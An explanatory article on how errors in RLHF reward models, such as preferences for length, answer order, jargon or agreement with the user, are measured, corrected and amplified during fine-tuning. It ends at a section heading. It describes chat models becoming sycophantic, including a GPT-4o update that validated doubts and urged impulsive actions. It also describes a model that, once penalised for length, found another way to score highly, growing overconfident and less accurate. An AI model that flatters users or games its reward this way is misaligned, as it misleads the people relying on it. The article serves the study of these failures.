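# How reward model errors and uncertainty reach the users of fine-tuned language models

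## What a reward model is and how its errors reach users

A reward model is a program, usually a language model itself, that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number that estimates how much people would like the answer. Developers use it to train chat models such as ChatGPT. Human raters cannot read every answer a model writes during training, so they judge a sample, and the reward model learns from those judgements to score the rest. This training method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

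The reward model's score is only an estimate, but training pushes the chat model towards whatever scores highly, including answers the reward model overrates. If the reward model scores flattering answers a little too high, the chat model tends to become more flattering. Users see the chat model's answers but not the scores that shaped them.

### How developers tune a chat model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which does not make it good at following instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow them. Hired raters wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Raters then ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the language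 model answered prompts from a pool of 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A later OpenAI account of ChatGPT's updates, which Willison quotes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, begins with the same imitation stage.

The last step produces the tuned model, which many papers call the policy. The reference model is the same model before reinforcement learning.

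Developers also have language models compare the answers in the second step, which is cheaper than having people do it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes human feedback as high-noise and low-bias, and AI feedback as low-noise and high-bias. That is, people often contradict each other, while an AI judge is more consistent but also more likely to repeat the same mistake.

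### From comparisons to scores

The standard way to turn comparisons into numbers is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. Suppose A scores 2.4 and B scores 2.0. The gap is 0.4 and sigmoid(0.4) is about 0.60, so the reward model predicts that raters will choose A in 60 comparisons out of 100. Training fits the scores to raters' actual choices by minimizing the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If raters choose A 60 times in 100, the gap that minimizes this average is log(60/40), or about 0.4.

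A reward model's prediction of which of two answers raters will prefer depends only on the gap between their scores. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the prediction unchanged, so a score of 2.4 means nothing by itself. OpenAI therefore had to choose a zero point for InstructGPT's scores, and shifted them so that the raters' own written answers averaged 0. A gap near zero may mean that raters split evenly between the two answers, or that the training data held too few similar answers to tell which one they prefer.

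Giving each answer a single score assumes that people's preferences fit on one consistent scale. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's *RLHF Book*, says that they fit badly. Preferences change during and after labelling and depend on context and framing. They can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), and they have many dimensions, which the score reduces to one.

### From scores to the tuned model

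In *Reinforcement Learning*, the textbook's chapter on the training step, Lambert simplifies each update to the direction that makes an answer more likely, multiplied by a measure of how good the answer was. The update makes the answer more likely if the measure is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Left alone, this process would drag the model towards whatever text scores highest, however odd. Developers therefore charge a price for moving away from the reference model. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

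average r(answer) − β × KL(tuned ‖ reference)

The average is over the tuned model's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(tuned probability / reference probability) over those answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they become more different. The weight β sets the size of the KL penalty, so a small β means strong optimisation pressure.

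This problem has an exact ideal solution:

tuned probability = reference probability × exp(r/β) / Z

where Z is whatever total makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof is short. Put both terms of the objective inside one average, and it becomes −β times the average of log(tuned / (reference × exp(r/β))). Dividing reference × exp(r/β) by Z turns it into a proper probability distribution; call that the target. The objective is now β log Z − β × KL(tuned ‖ target). Training cannot change Z, and KL is never negative, so the best possible tuned model is the one that equals the target.

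If the reference model gives only the earlier answers A and B, which scored 2.4 and 2.0, and gives them equally often, the formula multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.4/β). With β = 1, that factor is about 1.5, and the tuned model gives A 60% of the time, as often as raters chose it. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 55, and the tuned model gives A 98% of the time. A mild preference among raters has become near-uniform behaviour without any component malfunctioning.

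Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same solution but write β for the inverse quantity, so their exponent is βr and a large β means strong pressure. They note that PPO only approximates this solution, and does so when it runs close to convergence on a flexible enough model. Some systems apply the pressure without further training by drawing N answers from the model and keeping the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-N. Raising N has a similar effect to lowering β when the exponent is written r/β.

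### Where errors enter between rater and user

The process starts with raters, who are not the users. InstructGPT's raters were about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They read a customer's prompt without knowing where it came from and had to infer what the customer wanted. Some rater errors are slips, which largely average out when several raters' choices are combined. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, taking the most common choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

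Averaging across raters does not remove a preference they share. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that raters were asked only to make sure that summaries were accurate, but they preferred sentences copied wholesale from the source, "so our models learned to copy". Lambert's "low-bias" is therefore best read as a comparison with AI judges.

The comparisons used to train the reward model are the next source of error. They record which answer the labeler preferred but not why, and they provide no information about prompts that nobody included. InstructGPT's training data contained few prompts with false premises, and OpenAI suspected that this was why the tuned model offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. To save money, OpenAI also had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each, so the data could not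 show where a second contractor would have disagreed.

The reward model then has to generalise from this data. Lambert separates approximation error (no setting of the model fits the preferences exactly), estimation error (the data are finite) and optimisation error (training stops short of the best solution). InstructGPT's results give a sense of their combined size. Its training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5), and a second group, whose judgements OpenAI kept out of training, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (±1.3). OpenAI then split its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models' accuracy in predicting raters' choices fell slightly, from 72.4% (±0.4) for raters they had trained on to 69.6% (±0.9) for the group left out.

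An accuracy of 72.4% is hard to judge because guessing would give 50%, but disagreement among raters puts 100% out of reach. If two raters agree 73% of the time and judge independently, a perfect predictor of majority opinion would score between 73% and 84%. The ceiling is at the low end if every comparison is either unanimous or evenly split, and at the high end if all comparisons are equally contentious. Real comparisons do vary. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports agreement from about 65% to about 85%, depending on the rater and the difficulty. InstructGPT's reward model may therefore have been near its ceiling or as much as eleven points below it, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate. This accuracy also measures only the match with raters, so a reward model that had learned the preference for copied sentences would have scored well.

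Reinforcement learning adds further errors because it moves the model towards answers unlike the ones raters compared. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons involved answers from the model at its imitation stage. Once reinforcement learning had changed the model's answers, the reward model was partly extrapolating when it scored them, and training for high scores favours answers that are scored too highly. Abilities that the reward does not measure can also decline. InstructGPT's performance fell on several public benchmarks during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction back into training. The alternative of raising β lowered the reward and never fully restored performance on two reading-comprehension tests.

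A developer's checks may miss all of these errors before the tuned model reaches the user if the same raters who compared outputs for training also did the checking. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls that practice "perilous". A good result shows that the model has fitted the raters' judgements, but those judgements may not have captured what anyone cared about. The user then sees fluent text with no score and no sign of how firmly the comparisons supported it.

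### Bias, uncertainty and confidence

Three quantities are easy to confuse. Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for help with an essay about it.

Reward bias is a systematic error in the reward model's scores. For example, a reward model is biased towards agreement if it scores answers that go along with a user's mistake 0.4 higher, on average, than answers that correct it. When the tuned model picks up this bias, it becomes sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

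Reward uncertainty is how much the score could have differed under another, equally well-supported reward model. A developer might train five reward models, all equally accurate on held-out comparisons, and find that the score gap between agreeing and correcting ranges from −1 in one to +2 in another. The Bradley-Terry probability predicts how raters will divide and does not measure this uncertainty, since a reward model can predict a 60–40 split from a great deal of evidence or almost none.

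The third quantity is the tuned model's confidence that the capital is Canberra, measured either by the probability it gives the answer or by the words it uses ("I'm certain that..."). The model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often its answers are right.

Any of these can be bad while the others look fine. Five reward models trained on the same raters' judgments may all give nearly the same wrong score, so the bias is large but little uncertainty is visible. The tuned model's probabilities don't reveal either the bias or the uncertainty, because the ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that rises with the reward model's score. In the worked example above, the 98% came from a 60–40 preference among raters and a small β, with no new evidence about the question.

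Reward bias can also distort how sure the tuned model sounds. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to reward epistemic humility (openness about what one does not know). When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the tuned model replied that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. OpenAI suspected that the raters favoured hedged answers and that the reward model had learned this preference.

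### Reward signals besides the reward model

Developers now rarely rely on just one reward model. Lambert describes recipes that combine reward models with automatic checks, rubrics (lists of criteria for a particular prompt) and AI judges that follow written principles. Developers also use feedback from users. The exponential solution holds for any reward signal r, so a systematic error in any of these signals can grow in the same way.

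User feedback carries the same errors as human raters' judgments and adds others, because users click on what pleases them at that moment. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had made the model validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as explaining that it had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces an earlier company statement that blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. If a developer adds signals together, each new one reduces the relative weight of the others, and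 a bias that the old mix had suppressed can appear without any change to the reward model.

Written rules shift part of the problem to whoever writes them. A human or AI judge still has to apply the rules, and relies on its own preferences where they don't cover a case. The instruction to reward humility was also a sensible written rule.

Automatic checks, such as running a program against tests or passing a proof to a proof checker, do not inherit raters' tastes, but if faulty code passes the tests, training will favour faulty code. Shapira and colleagues treat a bias in such a check as a specification failure, whereas a bias in a learned reward reflects the people who gave the feedback. Fixing the check means rewriting the test, while fixing the learned reward means changing the raters, the instructions or the correction applied to the score. Automatic checks also cover only some of what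 people ask for, and a check that can grade a proof cannot grade a short story. In InstructGPT's data, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' prompts, while classification and question answering, which are easier to grade automatically, made up about 18%. Those shares date from 2022 and have surely changed since.

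## Finding a reward model's biases before training

Developers can test a reward model before training with it. They usually use a benchmark that measures how often the reward model gives the best of several answers the highest score. A reward model that does well on this test can still have large biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models, including the one then at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and all five had every bias the researchers looked for.

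Tests for particular biases require very different amounts of work. The ones described here range from scoring a few hundred pairs of answers with the reward model to training the same reward model 25 times.

### Pairs of answers that differ in one trait

The easiest test compares the reward model's scores for two answers to the same prompt that differ in one trait, such as length. The average difference over many prompts is the reward gap for that trait. Researchers often report a simpler measure, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the answer with the trait higher.

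Fein and colleagues tested whether length affects reward model scores using grade-school maths problems, because a solution can be lengthened without changing whether it is correct. For each problem they had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). They counted how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one. If length made no difference, padding the correct answer would not change how often this happened.

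| Reward model | Correct answer wins, normal length | Correct answer wins, padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model, built on the language model DeBERTa, could not do the maths, since its 49.5% is no better than guessing. Its 83.7% comes from scoring the longer answer higher. The four newer models favoured shorter answers and lost between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the old preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

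The penalty also depends on which prompts and answers are tested. The same researchers drew 64 ordinary answers to each maths question from a small Llama model, and among those the newer reward models' scores had almost no correlation with length (between −0.02 and +0.03). On open-ended instructions, the three Skywork models mildly favoured longer answers (+0.07 to +0.13). Unlike the matched pairs, these correlations do not hold quality fixed, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, the matched pairs showed a penalty on padding in maths solutions, not on length in general, and a developer building a general assistant would have to repeat the test on the kinds of prompts its users send.

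The researchers tested for answer order by listing four options in the user's question and moving the correct one around. On maths questions, the accuracy of Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard's top model, differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. The gap was about 2 points on general-knowledge questions. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models favoured the first. A tuned model could learn the same bias and favour whichever option a user mentions first.

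A test for agreement with the user added a suggestion to each question ("I think the answer is..."). For each reward model, the test used only questions that the model got right without the suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the five models favored the suggested answer between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. All five also gave hedged answers lower scores than direct ones.

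To test for bias toward particular writing styles, Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers to real users' prompts and measured how probable each one was under a given language model, compared with nine others. An answer that is unusually probable under Qwen2.5-7B, for example, is roughly in that model's style. The correlation between style and reward was weak on average, at about 0.1 in either direction. But all five reward models tended to give higher scores to answers in the style of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. This is weaker evidence of bias than a matched pair, because the answers may also differ in quality. For example, Skywork-Llama-8B tended to give lower scores to answers in the style of the old Llama 2 models, but those answers may have been worse.

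### Comparing the reward model with people

Most chatbot requests, unlike maths problems, have no single right answer, so it is natural to judge a reward model against people's preferences. A reward model that favours bullet points is biased only if it favours them more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the preferences of reward models and people on the same matched pairs of responses.

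The tests covered length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote each answer to add the trait, then rewrote that version to remove it. The reward models scored the two rewrites against each other, so any side effects of rewriting affected both. Three people judged each pair, and their majority judgment was used.

The four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Some of that is noise, since people also disagree with each other, as InstructGPT's raters did in about a quarter of comparisons. But noise does not explain why the rate varied so much between traits. It was above 50% for vagueness and jargon, which is worse than guessing. It was only about 15% for lists, because the reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time and people usually preferred it too.

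People and reward models each chose the flattering version about half the time, but they disagreed on 40.6% of individual pairs, where random choices would disagree on 50%. The reward models roughly matched how often people prefer flattery but had learned little about when people welcome it. Three commercial chat models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time, which is a concern for developers who replace human comparisons with AI ones.

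The researchers then looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. This preference for jargon was slight, but the reward models' bias toward it was large. On the test pairs, the five traits had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

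One plausible reason is that traits occur together in ordinary answers. For example, jargon often appears alongside real expertise. Raters who chose the expert answer may not have cared for its jargon, but the reward model can still learn to reward it. The test pairs differed only in jargon, and people liked it less.

This account rests on correlations, but the researchers also tested an intervention. They took comparisons in which neither answer had the trait, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and fine-tuned the reward models to score the chosen answer above the altered one. Average conflict with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on the first version of RewardBench barely changed. Nearly all of the gain came from vagueness (down 22.8 points) and jargon (down 17.1). Conflict rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. The reward models had not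 favoured those two traits more than people did, so the training overcorrected. The length penalty in the newer Skywork models may be the same mistake. Comparing a reward model's preferences with people's before correcting it would help to avoid this.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Another test starts from a question instead of a trait. The tester picks a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and has the reward model score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as an answer. The tester then ranks the tokens by score. The ranking covers every possible one-token answer, without sampling.

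An early use of this method compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The one that started from Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the one that started from Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, checked whether this was a fluke. They put 54 such questions to ten leading reward models, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They sorted the results using psychologists' lists of words for agency (success, skills, capability) and communion (love, friends, relationships). Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing, as expected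 if the scores reflect values and not just a bias toward certain words.

The difference is relative and moderate. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama-based reward model, and 5 communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based one.

A reward model starts life as a language model, so Christian and colleagues looked for the same split in Llama and Gemma themselves. They found it in the probabilities that the two models gave to the words, both in the chat versions and in the versions before any instruction training. They also turned around the exponential formula that links a reward to the tuned model:

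r(answer) = β × log(tuned probability / reference probability) + a constant for the prompt

Any two language models can go into this formula. With Gemma as the reference model and Llama as the tuned model, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The raw scores are mostly junk, because a token that neither model would ever produce can still have a huge ratio. The researchers therefore multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. Among about 85,500 tokens, "Freedom" then scored highest and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller Llama and Gemma models, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

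To test whether preference data removes this difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings. On about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, the difference narrowed early in training, but it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through and never disappeared. When they trained on varying amounts of data from another collection, mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

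That figure may not hold in other cases. A reward model built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models from other developers differed strikingly after more than 630,000, though their training method was designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too. The team trained only a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA), and training all the weights might give a different figure.

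The score is meant to reflect the raters' judgement, but here part of it comes from the developer's choice of starting model. This is a problem even though neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is clearly an error. Comparing several reward models would not reveal the starting model's influence if they were all built on the same language model.

One-word answers can reveal only some of a reward model's biases. Earlier work with answers of up to nine tokens found similar patterns, but a preference for padding or for agreeing with the user could not appear in a single word.

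### Auditing the comparisons

Auditing the preference data takes more work, because a person or a model has to label it. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to label the texts in a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They labeled 19 features. Two were the intended targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were "spoilers", such as eloquence and positive tone, which a reward model might learn by accident.

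They then fitted this equation to the scores of a reward model from the OpenAssistant project:

score = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + ... + b₁₉x₁₉ + error

Each x is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it does not, and a is a baseline for the prompt. Each b estimates the reward gap for one feature with the others held fixed. This estimate is less reliable than one from a matched pair, because it depends on the labels and on including every important feature, but a single fit covers all the features.

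The researchers measured the effect of this dataset by comparing the reward model with an earlier version that was not trained on it. The training mostly had the intended effect. The gap for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, on a scale that runs from about −8 to 6. The gap for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 but did not disappear.

Even so, the trained reward model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the comparisons. In 8% of all comparisons, the earlier version had been right and the training made it wrong. Some of these errors probably come from faults in the data. GPT-4 Turbo's labels did not distinguish between the two answers in 73% of comparisons. When they did, they matched the human choice 86% of the time if both versions of the reward model had been right, but only 34% of the time if both had been wrong. Either the raters made mistakes in those cases or language models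 share a view of helpfulness that people do not. Revel and colleagues lean towards the explanation that the data is confused, but they warn that using one language model to check another risks circularity.

Auditors can also test what a reward model has memorised, though this takes more compute. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained 25 copies of a small reward model, each on a different random subset of a dataset, so that each comparison was in the training data of 20 copies and left out of the other 5. If a model predicts the human choice only when it has trained on that comparison, it has memorised the comparison rather than learned a rule that covers it.

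In one dataset, with answers from 21 chat models, the identity of the model that wrote each answer was a strong predictor of memorisation. The reward models had learned to recognise the chat models that people usually preferred, and had to memorise the cases where a less popular one won. In the other dataset, comparisons from people with no more than secondary education stood out. Their written English was as good as that of the other participants and they discussed the same topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave. A developer who tested only for length and flattery would not have found this. Verhoeven and colleagues found it because the dataset recorded who the participants were.

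They also found that the reward models relied more on length and compliance when judging comparisons they had not trained on. The models gave high scores by default to long answers that did what the user asked, but had to memorise correct refusals and short answers one by one. The default matters more during reinforcement learning, because the reward model is then scoring responses it has not trained on.

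### Searching for unknown biases

A developer can also use a language model to suggest biases to test for. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had one propose candidate biases in plain English and refine them over several rounds. The search recovered known biases and found new ones. Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often gave higher scores to answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. Few people would have thought to check for a spacing bias. The paper's abstract also reports evidence that refining candidates over many rounds works better than proposing a large batch and keeping the best.

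In *RewardExplainer* (2026), researchers started with only 50 pairs of answers that a reward model had scored and generated possible explanations for each score difference. They filtered the explanations using altered answers and merged the rest into six suspected biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and putting numbers on uncertainty. When they retrained three reward models to counter these biases, the models did better on two bias benchmarks and kept most of their general ability. This is decent evidence that the suspected biases were real, although retraining on varied examples might have helped even if they weren't.

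*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses the reward model itself to find answers that it scores wrongly, without a plain-English list of biases.

### Removing a bias from the activations

A developer who finds a bias can retrain the reward model to correct it. Fein and colleagues tried a method that takes less computation, editing the model's internal state without changing its weights.

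The last layer of a reward model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, the activation vector h. A final step, the reward head, usually computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers, r = w·h + b. To find the direction that stands for length, the researchers averaged h over padded answers, averaged it over plain ones, subtracted, and scaled the difference to length 1. Call the result p. They then removed that direction from every new answer:

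h_new = h − α(p·h)p

The product p·h measures how far the activation points in the length direction. With α = 1 the formula removes all of it, and with a smaller α only part. Putting h_new into the reward head gives

r_new = r − α(p·h)(w·p)

The correction therefore depends on how strong the length signal is in the answer (p·h) and how much the head rewards that signal (w·p). If the head penalises length, w·p is negative and the correction raises the scores of long answers. The same formula can fix a bias in either direction, even if the developer doesn't know which.

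In a toy example, h has two numbers instead of thousands. The second number stands for length, so p = (0, 1), and the head is w = (1, 0.5) with b = 0. A padded wrong answer with h = (2, 3) scores 3.5, while a plain correct one with h = (2.2, 1) scores 2.7. With the second number removed, the scores are 2.0 and 2.2, so the correct answer scores higher.

To remove several biases, the researchers made the directions perpendicular to each other so they wouldn't subtract the same thing twice, then removed each in turn. Answer order needed several directions, one for each position in the list.

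On the padded maths answers, the correction raised AllenAI-Llama-8B from 56.2% to 75.5% and Skywork-Qwen-8B from 71.0% to 81.4%. Skywork-Llama-8B rose only slightly, from 67.7% to 69.8%. DeBERTa fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which is a partial improvement because it had only been rewarding length. Results for order were less consistent. The correction almost eliminated DeBERTa's large bias on multiple-choice maths, but it only cut the gap in Skywork-Llama-8B from 24 points to 19.

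Together, the length, order and hedging corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to new maths questions, the corrections raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the entire gain came from DeBERTa. Accuracy for the four newer models changed by 0.2 points or less. The answers were ordinary ones without padding, so there was little length bias to remove.

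The method works when a bias lies along one direction that carries little else. To check whether a bias lies along one direction, the researchers trained a linear classifier to use activations to tell the two kinds of answer apart, removed the direction it found, and trained another. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the first classifier for length in AllenAI-Llama-8B scored 0.996 and the second scored 0.509, so one direction held practically all the information about length.

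Sycophancy is different because agreeing with the user is often right. A correction would have to separate agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with correct ones, and the first classifier scored only between 0.49 and 0.77 on this task. The activations seem to represent both as agreement, so removing that direction also removes agreement with correct suggestions. In one set of reasoning questions, removing it cut the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B followed a wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0%, but also cut the rate at which a correct suggestion led the model to fix its own mistake from 57.0% to 16.8%. On maths questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B followed wrong suggestions more often and fixed its mistakes less often.

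For style, the first classifier reached between 0.66 and 0.85, so a single direction captured only part of the signal. Fein and colleagues argue that style is mixed up with content and that its effect on the score changes from prompt to prompt, so no single correction can fit every case. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for sycophancy.

### Biases that nobody listed

Most of these tests start from a list of traits that researchers chose in advance. Fein and colleagues chose a set of biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues chose five traits, and Revel and colleagues chose 19 features and acknowledge that their method does not systematically identify spoilers. The vocabulary scan ranks the whole vocabulary, but researchers needed word lists to turn the rankings into a finding about values. A reward model that passes all of these tests may still have biases that the chosen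 traits and prompts did not cover.

Automated search adds to the list of known biases, but it still favours biases that a language model can generate and state in a sentence. That language model may also share blind spots with the reward model it is checking. Nobody knows how many biases a search has missed, because no reward model has a complete list of known biases to compare the results against. Researchers could plant a few biases in a reward model and count how many the search finds, but planted biases may be easier to find than natural ones.

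Another problem is that these tests all score existing answers, while training produces new ones. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a small Llama model against Skywork-Llama-8B and subtracted a penalty for length from the score. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change from before training, so the penalty caused both changes. With long answers penalized, the model had learned another way to score highly.

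Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing a corrected reward on a fixed set of answers can fail to show whether the correction removed the bias, shifted the training pressure to another trait, or went too far and made the answers worse. This is true even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set, because the set may not include the answers that the tuned model will later write. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart.

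The proposed remedy is to optimise against the corrected reward, by reinforcement learning or best-of-N with at least two different reference models, and measure changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. This would have caught the overconfidence, but it would miss changes nobody thought to measure, such as a shift towards redundant spacing.

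## Predicting how training will amplify a bias

A developer who has found a bias in a reward model can partly predict how training will affect it. The exponential formula for the ideal tuned model needs only the reference model's answers and the reward model's scores, so the developer can use it before training starts to predict whether a trait will become more or less common. Predicting when training will start to make the answers worse overall is harder, and most of what researchers know about that comes from experiments.

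### Why a trait becomes more common

Take a single prompt and a trait such as agreeing with the user's mistake. Let g be 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for an answer without it. Let w = exp(r/β), the factor by which the formula multiplies an answer's probability before rescaling. All averages below are over the reference model's answers. The rescaling total Z is the average of w, so the trait's share of the tuned model's answers is the average of g × w, divided by Z. Subtracting the share before training, which is the average of g, gives

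change in share = [average(g × w) − average(g) × average(w)] / Z = Cov(g, w) / Z

The part in brackets is the covariance of g and w, which is positive when answers with the trait tend to have above-average weights. Shapira and colleagues proved this result.

If a share p of the reference model's answers have the trait, the formula becomes

change in share = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average weight of answers with the trait and m₀ is the average weight of the rest. Under weak pressure, when β is large compared with the scores, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β and Z is close to 1. Then

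change in share ≈ p(1 − p) × reward gap / β

So under weak pressure the sign of the reward gap decides the direction.

In the Sydney example, suppose that half of the reference model's answers agree with the user and that every agreeing answer scores 0.4 above every correcting one. With β = 1, the approximation predicts that agreement will grow by 10 percentage points, and the exact formula gives 9.9. With β = 0.1, the approximation predicts growth of 100 points, which is impossible because agreement starts at 50%. The exact formula gives 48 points, which takes agreement to 98%, so the approximation greatly overestimates the increase but still predicts the right direction.

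If the reference model never shows the trait, p(1 − p) is zero and nothing changes, however large the gap, because the formula can only reweight answers that the model already gives. Shapira and colleagues infer that a reference model that is sure of the facts, whatever the user believes, has almost nothing to amplify. This is true under weak pressure, but strong pressure can still spread a rare trait. With the same gap of 0.4 and β = 0.1, a trait that starts in 1% of answers ends up in 36%, and one that starts in 0.01% ends up in about 0.5%.

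Strong pressure can also reverse the direction of the change, because the weight grows so fast with the score that a few very high scores can outweigh all the others. Suppose that half of the reference model's answers correct the user and all score 1. The other half agree with the user, and 99% of them score 0 while 1% score 5. Agreeing answers then average 0.05, so the reward gap is −0.95 and the reward model seems to discourage sycophancy. Agreement falls from 50% to 40% with β = 2 and to 48% with β = 1, but it rises to 97% with β = 0.5. (Shapira and colleagues give the opposite example, in which rare high scores favor the correcting answers.) A developer who plans to train hard therefore has to check the highest scores as well as the averages, which takes a large sample. In this example, a sample of 64 agreeing answers would include no high scores about half the time.

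Best-of-N works similarly but uses ranks instead of scores. The chance that best-of-N selects an answer is proportional to the answer's quantile (the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher) raised to the power N − 1. A trait becomes more common if this value is higher on average for answers with the trait than for answers without it. In the same example, best-of-16 cuts agreement from 50% to 8%, because few batches of 16 contain one of the agreeing answers that score 5. In best-of-1,000, nearly every batch contains one, and agreement rises to 99%.

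### How raters' choices create the gap

The reward gap for agreement comes from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and preferences that fit on one scale, the gap equals the average log odds that raters choose the agreeing answer in these pairs. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every such pair, the gap is again about 0.4.

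The win rate of agreeing answers is not enough to predict the sign of the gap. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons with correcting ones, while the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1%. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall. But the absurd ones have log odds of about −4.6, which lowers the average log odds to −0.09, so weak training pressure would slightly reduce agreement.

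The sign can also be wrong if a single score per answer cannot represent the raters' preferences. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers where raters' average log odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting scores favour correction by 0.07. They prove that this reversal cannot happen if the raters' average preference is strong enough compared with the reward model's average error in predicting their choices.

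Raters who know that a user is wrong may still prefer an answer that agrees, because it seems kinder. Others may prefer it because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes cause much of the bias, it should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such judgments makes models more sycophantic, but they did not test this. If they are right, the thumbs-up clicks that OpenAI used for its GPT-4o update are riskier to train on than hired raters' comparisons, because every click comes from the person who wrote the prompt.

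### Testing the prediction

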